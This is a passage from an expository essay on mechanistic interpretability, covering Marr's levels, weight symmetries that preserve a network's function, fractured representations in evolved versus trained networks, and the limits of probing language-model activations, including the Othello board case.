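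In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* for the view that Smolensky rejected. They counted a level as cognitive if and only if its states encode properties of the world. Showing that neurons form a network, on this view, doesn't settle how representations are organised. They argued that thoughts have parts and a structure, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They held that connectionist theories lack such structured representations, and that the usual arguments for networks make sense only if networks are what a symbolic system runs on. *Connectionism and the language of thought* presents this as a dilemma in which networks either associate unstructured representations, which explains too little, or use structured ones, which makes them implementations. It then argues that the dilemma rests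 on a misunderstanding.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion helps the defender of features. If a direction represents the bridge, it belongs to a cognitive level by their test, however many neurons it runs across. They noted that Smolensky's fine-grained units also represent things, but "slice them thinner". Their demand for structure is harder to meet, because even a complete list of features doesn't show how a network combines "John", "Mary" and "loves" into the thought that John loves Mary rather than the thought that Mary loves John.

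### Where the levels blur in deep learning

Marr thought the three levels were only partly independent. In the conversation that closes *Vision*, he answers "Not really" when asked whether they are really independent, but adds that the computational theory is rather independent of the other two. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, called the threefold division promising but misleading, and it is even harder to apply to trained networks.

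A cash register computes the function its engineers wanted, but a network may not compute the function its training objective describes. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, puts next-token prediction at the computational level and argues that calling language models pattern matchers describes only the pressure that shaped them. Describing a river as gravity acting on water is similarly true but doesn't explain the river's course. That is a good reason not to mistake the objective for an algorithm, but the objective may also be the wrong description of the computational level. Suppose engineers train a network to predict totals from supermarket receipts, none of which includes a refund. A network that adds correctly and one that ignores minus signs could both score perfectly in training, yet only the first meets Marr's condition about refunds.

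Marr's levels still apply to a trained network, but they are hard to use. The network computes some function, and we can ask why that function suits the task, but we can't infer the function from the training objective. Davies and Khakzar make a related distinction between a network and the process that produced it. They describe an analysis of networks trained to choose rewarding actions, in which the top level was maximising reward, the middle level was the learning algorithm and the lowest was the software design. That analysis can be correct without telling us what the finished network represents. He et al. recommend studying the finished system's behaviour, as researchers do with animals.

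Training adjusts a network's weights directly, without anyone first choosing an algorithm for them to carry out. Researchers attribute an algorithm to the weights afterwards. This limits Olah's analogy, because trained weights resemble a program written straight into machine code, and there may be no exact source code to recover. The analogy can still hold, since it requires only that the memory divide into variables we can understand separately. Olah admits that this division isn't always obvious even in ordinary software.

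Some networks do have exact source code. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes RASP, a language whose programs researchers can compile into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Marr's levels fit such a network about as neatly as they fit the cash register, so the architecture doesn't make them hard to apply. The lack of a designer doesn't rule them out either, since Marr devised them for the visual system, which nobody designed. But without a designer, we have no guarantee that there is a simple and exact algorithm to find.

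A third difficulty is that training determines the data format and the processing steps together. An engineer can choose decimal digits first and then compare ways of adding them, but training changes all the layers at once. For example, the number h = f₁ − f₂ from the first section stores two properties. A later layer can recover the second property by reversing the sign of h and replacing negative results with zero. If that layer had other weights, the same value of h might not indicate the second property. Olah makes a similar point about software, where the line y = x + 5 means little until we know what x and y are, which depends on how the program uses them.

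This isn't a failure of Marr's levels, because he put representation and algorithm on the same level and expected the choice of algorithm to depend on the representation. But a study that describes what a network represents, and not the steps that use those representations, covers only half of the middle level.

The architecture also influences the format. Many layers apply a fixed rule to each neuron separately, and Olah suggests that this encourages features to line up with single neurons, much as processors that work on whole bytes encourage programmers to store one item in each byte. Marr allowed for the implementation level to influence the level above it in this way. Vilas and colleagues consider this influence an advantage because what researchers learn at one level narrows the search at another.

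The most serious of these difficulties is that an algorithm may describe a network only approximately. Suppose the algorithm that He and colleagues describe for matching verbs to subjects predicted a network's activations and answers on 97% of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland would probably consider it a useful approximation to a finer-grained account, as they do Newtonian mechanics. But physicists know where Newtonian mechanics breaks down, while a researcher may not know what the other 3% of sentences have in common, and those sentences could matter most.

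Defenders of the levels have several replies. Rumelhart and McClelland suggest that the algorithmic level contains many sublevels, so a coarse algorithm can approximate a finer one without either being mere implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow explanations to match a network to a greater or lesser degree. They also agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose a measure of precision. Causal abstraction offers a formal link between the levels by comparing the effects of interventions on an algorithm and on a network.

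These replies work as long as some description is much shorter than the full trace and still close to what the network does. Marr's scheme doesn't guarantee that such a description exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They say mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If the conjecture were false of some network, we would have nothing to put on the middle level except the forward pass, and the levels would fail in the sense that matters to interpretability. Whether a short, accurate description exists could also vary between behaviours of a single network, so an algorithmic feature claim should state which inputs it covers and how much error it allows.

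## Checking which changes to the weights leave the claim true

Marr's levels can leave it unclear whether a feature claim concerns what a network computes or how it does so. A more mechanical check is to change the weights so that the network still gives the same output for every input, and see whether the claim is still true. If the claim has become false, it depends on more than the input-output function, since that function hasn't changed.

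A survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), gives the strict definition of such a function-preserving change. If f(θ, x) is the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, a change from θ to θ′ preserves the function when

f(θ′, x) = f(θ, x) for every possible input x.

Looser definitions require only that the training error stays the same, or that the outputs stay the same on some set of data. A change could meet such a definition and still make the network behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

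A claim is about a network's input-output function only if it stays true under every change to the weights that preserves that function. A single such change that makes the claim false therefore shows that the claim is not about the function. If the claim stays true under all the changes researchers know of, that is weaker evidence that it is about the function, because nobody has a complete list of these changes for deep networks.

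### Three networks with the same output

Networks A, B and C all compute the function y = a + 2b, where a and b are any two numbers. Each has one hidden layer, whose units only add up weighted inputs, with no ReLU. Network C also has a second hidden unit whose weights are all zero.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active hidden units | a, b | a + b, a − b | a + 2b |
| Output weights | 1, 2 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
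| "Unit 1 carries a" | true | false | false |
| "a can be read linearly from the hidden layer" | true | true | false |
| "The output rises by 1 when a does" | true | true | true |

B gives the right output because 1.5(a + b) − 0.5(a − b) = a + 2b. Only the claim in the last row is about the input-output function. "Unit 1 carries a" depends on which unit computes what. The claim that a can be read linearly from the hidden units is weaker, and it holds in B because half the sum of the two units is a.

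In C, a linear reading of a does badly but not as badly as guessing. Suppose a and b are independent and both have variance 1. The hidden unit h = a + 2b then has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and its covariance with a is 1. The best linear estimate of a is h/5 (plus a constant if the averages aren't zero), and it achieves

R² = (covariance)² / (variance of a × variance of h) = 1² / (1 × 5) = 0.2.

The same calculation for b gives 0.8. A probe for a would therefore beat chance on C, although C has no separate record of a.

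Whether C's hidden layer contains a depends on which values the inputs can take. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, then h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a is 1 exactly when h is odd, so a nonlinear decoder could recover a perfectly. If a and b can be any numbers, a = 1 with b = 0 gives the same h as a = −1 with b = 1, and no decoder could tell these cases apart.

Multiplying A's hidden vector by an invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse turns A into B, and the two cancel in the output. No invertible matrix turns A into C this way, because C's hidden layer has lost the part of the input that doesn't affect the output. Changes to the weights that preserve a network's function can therefore rearrange the information inside it or remove some of it.

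Failing the test doesn't make a claim purely structural. "Unit 1 affects the output with a weight of 1" is false in B, yet it describes a causal role, which is one of the other senses of function. The test only rules out the reading on which the claim is about the input-output function. (In C, raising the hidden unit by 1 has the same effect on the output as raising a by 1, which complicates interventions.)

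### Exact symmetries of real networks

The nonlinear steps in real networks rule out most of the mixing that turns A into B, but many changes to the weights still leave the network's output exactly the same. An engineer can swap two neurons in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This can falsify "neuron 7 detects curves" but not "some neuron detects curves". She can also divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten, since a tenth of the input produces a tenth of the activation. After that change, a claim that the neuron's activation exceeds 5 on every picture of a dog would probably be false.

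Splitting a neuron into two copies and halving each copy's outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the input-output function doesn't determine how many neurons detect a given property. Adding a neuron with outgoing weights of zero also leaves the outputs unchanged, whatever its incoming weights are. If a single neuron can detect curves from the previous layer's activations, adding that neuron makes "the network has a curve neuron" true of a network that had none.

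Transformers allow a further change that affects most feature claims about language models. Ashkboos and colleagues proved in 2024 that rotating the residual stream can leave the output unchanged, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses this result to compress models. Every matrix that writes to the stream also applies the rotation, and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes it. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the symmetry is exact only if all these matrices change together.

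The vector (3, 4) from the first section has a reading of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). One rotation turns the vector into (5, 0) and the direction into (1, 0), and the reading is still 5. The claim that some direction tracks the Golden Gate Bridge therefore stays true after rotation, and the angles between that direction and its neighbours stay the same. Rotation doesn't preserve claims about one coordinate of the stream or the accuracy of a saved list of the direction's coefficients.

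The rotation has to be compatible with the steps that rescale the vector between layers. One common step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which rotation doesn't change. If the model also scales each coordinate by a learned amount, that scaling has to be moved into the neighbouring weights first. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so not every rotation is compatible with it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too, leaving only an RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that engineers can even map the stream into more dimensions without changing the output.

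Rotating the activations can change the network's output, even if the rotation is later undone, when a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately in between, as it does inside a transformer's feed-forward layers. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.4, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Swapping the two coordinates before the ReLU and swapping them back afterwards doesn't change the result. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) therefore rotates the residual stream but only permutes the neurons inside feed-forward layers.

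The axes of single neurons are therefore special in feed-forward layers in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. This corresponds to Olah's suggestion that such rules encourage features to line up with neurons. A claim about one feed-forward neuron is more likely to describe a real unit of the computation, though it still isn't a claim about the input-output function.

### How freely the inside can vary

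In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden layer can vary in networks like A, B and C. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. Usually many pairs of matrices reach the lowest possible training error, and together they form the solution manifold. Along this manifold, the weights and hidden activations can change continuously while the outputs on the training data stay fixed.

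Braun and colleagues divide the manifold into four overlapping classes. In the table, X holds the training inputs, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The last column concerns the dot products between the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs, a standard measure of how similarly a network represents two inputs.

| Class | Requirement besides lowest training error | Similarities between hidden vectors |
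|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | none | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | smallest ‖W₂W₁‖² | nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

They call a representation task-specific if the training data fix these similarities, and task-agnostic if the similarities depend on the particular weights. To show how little the task constrains task-agnostic representations, they used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a general linear solution whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. It solves the task as well as any other solution, but its hidden layer doesn't reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items have more similar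 hidden vectors the closer they are in the hierarchy. Even there, the hidden layer can be rotated, so the task doesn't determine what any single neuron represents.

The researchers also fitted a linear decoder to a hidden layer and then moved along the manifold. The decoder soon became inaccurate. An alarm tied to one direction might also become inaccurate after retraining.

Next they looked for a requirement that would force a network to have a task-specific representation. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, and the solutions most robust to this noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones. Low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't force such a representation, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

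Networks A, B and C show why. Let a and b be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise of variance s to both inputs produces an average squared error of 5s in all three networks, since they compute the same function. Adding small independent noise, also of variance s, to every weight produces an error of about 12s in A, 9s in B and 7s in C.

Ordinary training may favour small weights, and Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures could explain why separately trained networks, and even brains, often have similar representations. They call this a bias rather than a general principle. The bias also doesn't guarantee that a network will have a particular feature. Among all the networks that compute a + 2b, the one with the smallest weights is a rescaled version of C, and no linear readout can recover a from it. A task-specific representation keeps the information required for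 the output, which may not include the properties researchers have named.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Nobody can yet describe the whole solution manifold of a nonlinear network, so Braun and colleagues tested examples. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations on 1,024 training images, viewed together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image, although its exact outputs could change. Even with only changes that preserve the function exactly, they could make the similarities between hidden vectors task-agnostic.

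The results on noise also largely carried over. Rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding idle ones made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise. Duplication increased this sensitivity the least because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

In one respect, a nonlinear network's function constrains its weights more than a linear network's does. A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary, where its weighted sum passes zero, and the network's function can bend there. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a catalogue of known symmetries. They proved that if the neurons at a boundary together bend the function, every equivalent network must also have a neuron that switches there, though it may switch in the opposite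 direction. For example, the function y = ReLU(a) bends at a = 0. The claim "some neuron switches at a = 0" describes how the network is built, but it stays true under every change in the catalogue because the bend is part of the function. For claims like this one, in networks of this kind, we can't separate what the network computes from how it is built.

Much of the rest can vary. Theiss and colleagues showed that every symmetry in their catalogue affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Added features can swamp the necessary ones when a researcher compares the hidden layer with a reference, such as recordings from a brain. Suppose the researcher uses P inputs, none of which is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights). With P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs, the similarities between inputs in the hidden layer can come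 arbitrarily close to a perfect positive or negative correlation with those in any reference. For ten inputs, that takes 44 extra neurons.

Some researchers expect harder tasks to force networks into similar solutions, since fewer solutions would work. Theiss and colleagues argue that this needn't happen if networks grow along with their tasks, because the extra neurons again allow different solutions. Requiring the smallest possible weights removes this freedom and the added features. Under certain conditions, only one pattern of similarities then remains, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

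### Networks that draw the same skull

In most of the examples so far, someone rewrote a network on purpose. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that acquired nearly the same function in different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel therefore shows everything it does. Plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel likewise shows that neuron's behaviour on every input, which would be impossible for a language model.

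Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same architecture and random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked the same.

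The hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and many neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns that look little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network draws the two halves of the skull by separate computations, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

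Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. For the published figures, they chose sweeps that present both kinds of network at their best, but they also released the full set.

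Both networks draw a symmetrical skull, but only the evolved one seems to have a feature for the mouth. The claim about the mouth therefore isn't about the input-output function, or at least not about that alone. The two networks don't compute exactly the same function, because the trained one matches the skull closely but not perfectly, but this small mismatch can't easily explain the difference between their sweeps. The sweeps show what nearby networks would draw, and networks with the same function can have very different neighbours, as A, B and C do under weight noise.

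One objection is that the trained network might be well organised along directions other than its neurons, just as a is present in B but not in any single unit. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They replotted each layer along its directions of greatest variance, which revealed only slightly more order. They also varied the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's picture still broke up, while the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways. These results make it unlikely that rotating the axes would reveal good organisation in the trained network, although the team did not try every rotation.

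Their evidence that language models have the same problem is much weaker. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Neither result reveals much about the models' internal structure, since the trained skull network is fractured inside and still makes no visible mistakes.

### Replies and follow-up studies

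In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) attributes fractured representations to missing constraints. Training on outputs doesn't determine a model's internal variables, so two models can have identical observable behavior and still respond differently when someone edits those variables. The argument is theoretical and has no experiments behind it, but it fits what Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks.

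Other studies suggest that gradient descent isn't the only cause. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained most of its weights from random values. This gave partly organised features, many of them symmetrical. They also used the weight sweep to score networks by the share of weights that one can disturb while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. Removing near-duplicate neurons and retraining raised the score above zero, whereas networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods all scored zero. The result also depended on depth, and the best depth was different for each picture. A high score shows that the picture is stable, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has a feature for any part of the picture.

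Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including two of the original authors, Lehman and Stanley, tried a more direct remedy in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activations, and trained the network both to draw a butterfly and to make those activations easy to reconstruct. The network drew almost the same butterfly as ordinary training produced, but its internal patterns were much more regular. With the same method, a small transformer needed about one-twelfth as much training to master division modulo 97, which suggests that a network's internal organisation can affect how quickly it learns.

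Human taste may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures. Sweeping the weights of one resulting network, which draws a skull, changed the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left it a skull, but the weights did not control parts such as the mouth or eyes separately. This result comes from a single network, and its skull is cruder than the original.

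Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) found that many vision models learn the same concept separately for each of several input regimes, which looks like fracture. But Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that small transformers trained by gradient descent strongly tend to learn orderly representations. Each token in their data combined the outputs of five hidden processes running in parallel, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with the processes in subspaces at right angles to one another.

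This shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce disorder, at least on synthetic data with clean parts. It doesn't directly contradict Kumar and colleagues, who looked for duplicated computation rather than for where information lies in the activations. A transformer could keep each of five processes in its own subspace and still update each one by a patchwork of special cases.

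## Testing whether the information is in the activations, and in what form

Researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a layer's activations contain information about a property of the input, as Azaria and Mitchell did for the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts the property on new inputs, the activations contain that information. This is a very weak conclusion for a language model, because its activations contain nearly all the information in the input.

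### Why nearly everything is present

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived this from information theory. Let S be a sentence, T the part of speech of one of its words, and R the vectors that a network computes from the sentence. The mutual information I(T; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). But if no two sentences produce the same vectors, someone could in principle look up the sentence from its vectors, so I(T; R) is also at least I(T; S). Therefore

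I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The same is true of any other property of the sentence, and even of a network with random weights, as long as its vectors are unique. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

They assumed that the vectors are unique, which seemed safe because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, the kind that generate text from left to right. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Their theorem says that, with probability one, different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. It assumes that:

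- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite;
- every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the ReLU lacks;
- the initial weights are random draws from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The number h = f₁ − f₂ from the first section shows why collisions are unlikely. It is 0 both when neither property is present and when both are, but only because the weights 1 and −1 cancel exactly. With weights of 1 and −0.9, the four cases give four different values, 0, 1, −0.9 and 0.1. The weights that cause a collision lie on a few lines in the plane of possible weights, and a random draw has zero probability of landing on one of them. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the same reasoning works for whole transformers, and that gradient descent doesn't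 move the weights into the set where collisions happen.

They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, exactly recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from one layer of GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds for each. It used the vectors at every position because nobody has an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last vector alone.

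The theorem covers prompts, not arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models aren't invertible as functions on a continuous space, which is why network C in the previous section loses information. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that the proof doesn't cover low-precision training either. In von Strauss's tests, rounding activations to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a few. These exceptions are minor, so the mere presence of information is still uninteresting.

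Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, the reason isn't missing information. By the same argument, success means little if there is no limit on the probe's power. A probing result is informative only when we restrict the decoder, and it then tells us whether the information is in a format that this kind of decoder can read. That is a structural claim, relative to a class of decoders. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their example, a successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because the layer might hold some other property that correlates with refusal.

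The format of the information affected even Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. By their argument, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. Yet in six of eleven languages, their probes extracted slightly less from BERT. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and recommended that researchers define and study ease of extraction instead of the amount of information.

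### Two properties in one number

We can trace the ReLU decoder's large advantage over linear ones on h = f₁ − f₂ case by case. If each property is independently present on 5% of inputs, the best linear estimate of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, while the ReLU decoder replaces negative values of h with zero.

| Present | Share of inputs | h | Linear estimate of f₁ | ReLU estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
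| neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 4.75% | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| second only | 4.75% | −1 | −0.45 | 0 |
| both | 0.25% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The second property drags the linear estimate down to −0.45, and the ReLU removes exactly this error. In general, if each property is present with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p). The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are present, so its average squared error is p² and

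R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is about 0.95 when p is 0.05. For the linear decoder, the covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is twice that, so R² is 0.5 whatever p is. As Shi and colleagues note, a low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

The result also depends on whether the probe is a classifier or a regression. Many probes called linear are classifiers, which compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold. The rule "the first property is present if h exceeds 0.5" is right on 99.75% of inputs, compared with 95% for always answering "absent". So f₁ is easy to read with a linear classifier, even though it is hard to read with a linear regression.

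Removing the collision hardly changes this. With weights of 1 and −0.9, h determines both properties, but the best linear estimates still have an R² of only about 0.55 and 0.45. The ReLU decoder still fails when both properties are present, because it outputs 0.1 for the first and 0 for the second.

The gap between decoders can be much larger in a wide layer. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs to recover every combination of up to k active features grows nearly as k². For decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the number grows only as k, apart from logarithmic factors. Linear probes could therefore miss many features that a layer holds. But a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation runs an optimisation for every input, and a later layer of the network may be unable to do the same.

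### Choosing a probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, which is right for estimating how much information the activations contain. To learn what form that information takes, we need to know how much computation the probe performs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

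| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made it more selective. Less training data and a penalty on large weights could also help, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

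A second baseline is the same probe on an untrained network. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones but kept its word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, against 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 on the random layers and 31.4 on the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained network. The two baselines are worth using together, because an untrained network shows what training contributed and a control task shows what the probe could have memorised. (Later sections apply the untrained baseline to alignment maps and sparse autoencoders.)

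Sometimes the more powerful probe finds more. In finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, and the simplest suitable probe scored 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that some of the information isn't available in the simpler format. However, the more powerful probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its extra accuracy is hard to interpret without first restricting the probe.

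Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because selectivity penalises memorisation, though learning a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. In one sense they do contain them, since anything that identifies the word also determines its random tag.

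Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total is higher if the probe is complicated or slow to learn. Researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Of these methods, this one probably comes closest to measuring ease of extraction, as Pimentel and colleagues wanted to do.

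A good control preserves the shortcut that a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, so they were detecting more than position.

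When a linear probe scores poorly, researchers can also train a probe with a hidden layer to check whether the information is there in a nonlinear form. In one case in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the linear probe reached only 56.0% and the probe with a hidden layer reached 52.5%, so the restriction to linear decoders probably did not cause the low score.

### The Othello board

The best-known dispute about probe format concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and capture each other's discs by flipping them. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves, with no board or rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to predict from the activations whether the square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Probes with a hidden layer were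 accurate, but linear probes did badly.

This left open whether the network computed the board state or the probes did. The activations almost certainly identify the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board state from that list by replaying the game.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that linear probes worked after all if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. In a related study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes with these labels rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth.

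A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × s.

If all four combinations of m and s are equally common, c is uncorrelated with both, so a linear regression on m and s explains none of the variation in colour. Even the best linear classifier gets only three of the four combinations right, although one multiplication would give the exact answer. If we tested only positions where black is about to move, "black" and "mine" would mean the same thing, and the linear probe for colour would work.

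The relabelling changed only the description, since the network's weights and activations stayed the same. Given whose turn it is, the two sets of labels carry the same information, but they describe different formats. A linear decoder can read who owns each square, but not the colour of its disc. The ownership labels also suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own. A network that represents ownership can therefore use one rule for both players.

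Interventions also support the ownership labels. Nanda and colleagues controlled the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors along the directions they had found. Turning a black disc white with these directions requires a push towards "yours" when black is about to move and towards "mine" when white is, whereas a single direction for colour would need the same push in both cases.

However, relabelling moves the nonlinear step from the probe into the label. A researcher who tries many labellings until a linear probe succeeds has in effect used a more powerful class of decoders, and should give the control task the same number of attempts. This matters less in Othello, because the rules of the game give an independent reason for the labels. The accuracy figures alone are less convincing, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that linear probes succeeded even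 on a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the idea with different methods and also concluded that such models learn the board.

### Unequal shares of the activations

One feature may take up far more of the activations than another, even when a simple probe can decode both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of 32 binary inputs: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both properties mattered equally to the output, and the networks learned to produce both without error on new inputs.

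To measure each feature's share of the variance in the activations, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. A linear probe could already read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, but training still increased that feature's share, and kept increasing it long after the network had mastered the feature.

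The hard feature was no less effective despite its smaller share. For each feature, the researchers took the average difference between activations with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip the network's answer about either property on every test input without affecting its answer about the other, and the hard feature required a smaller change to the activations.

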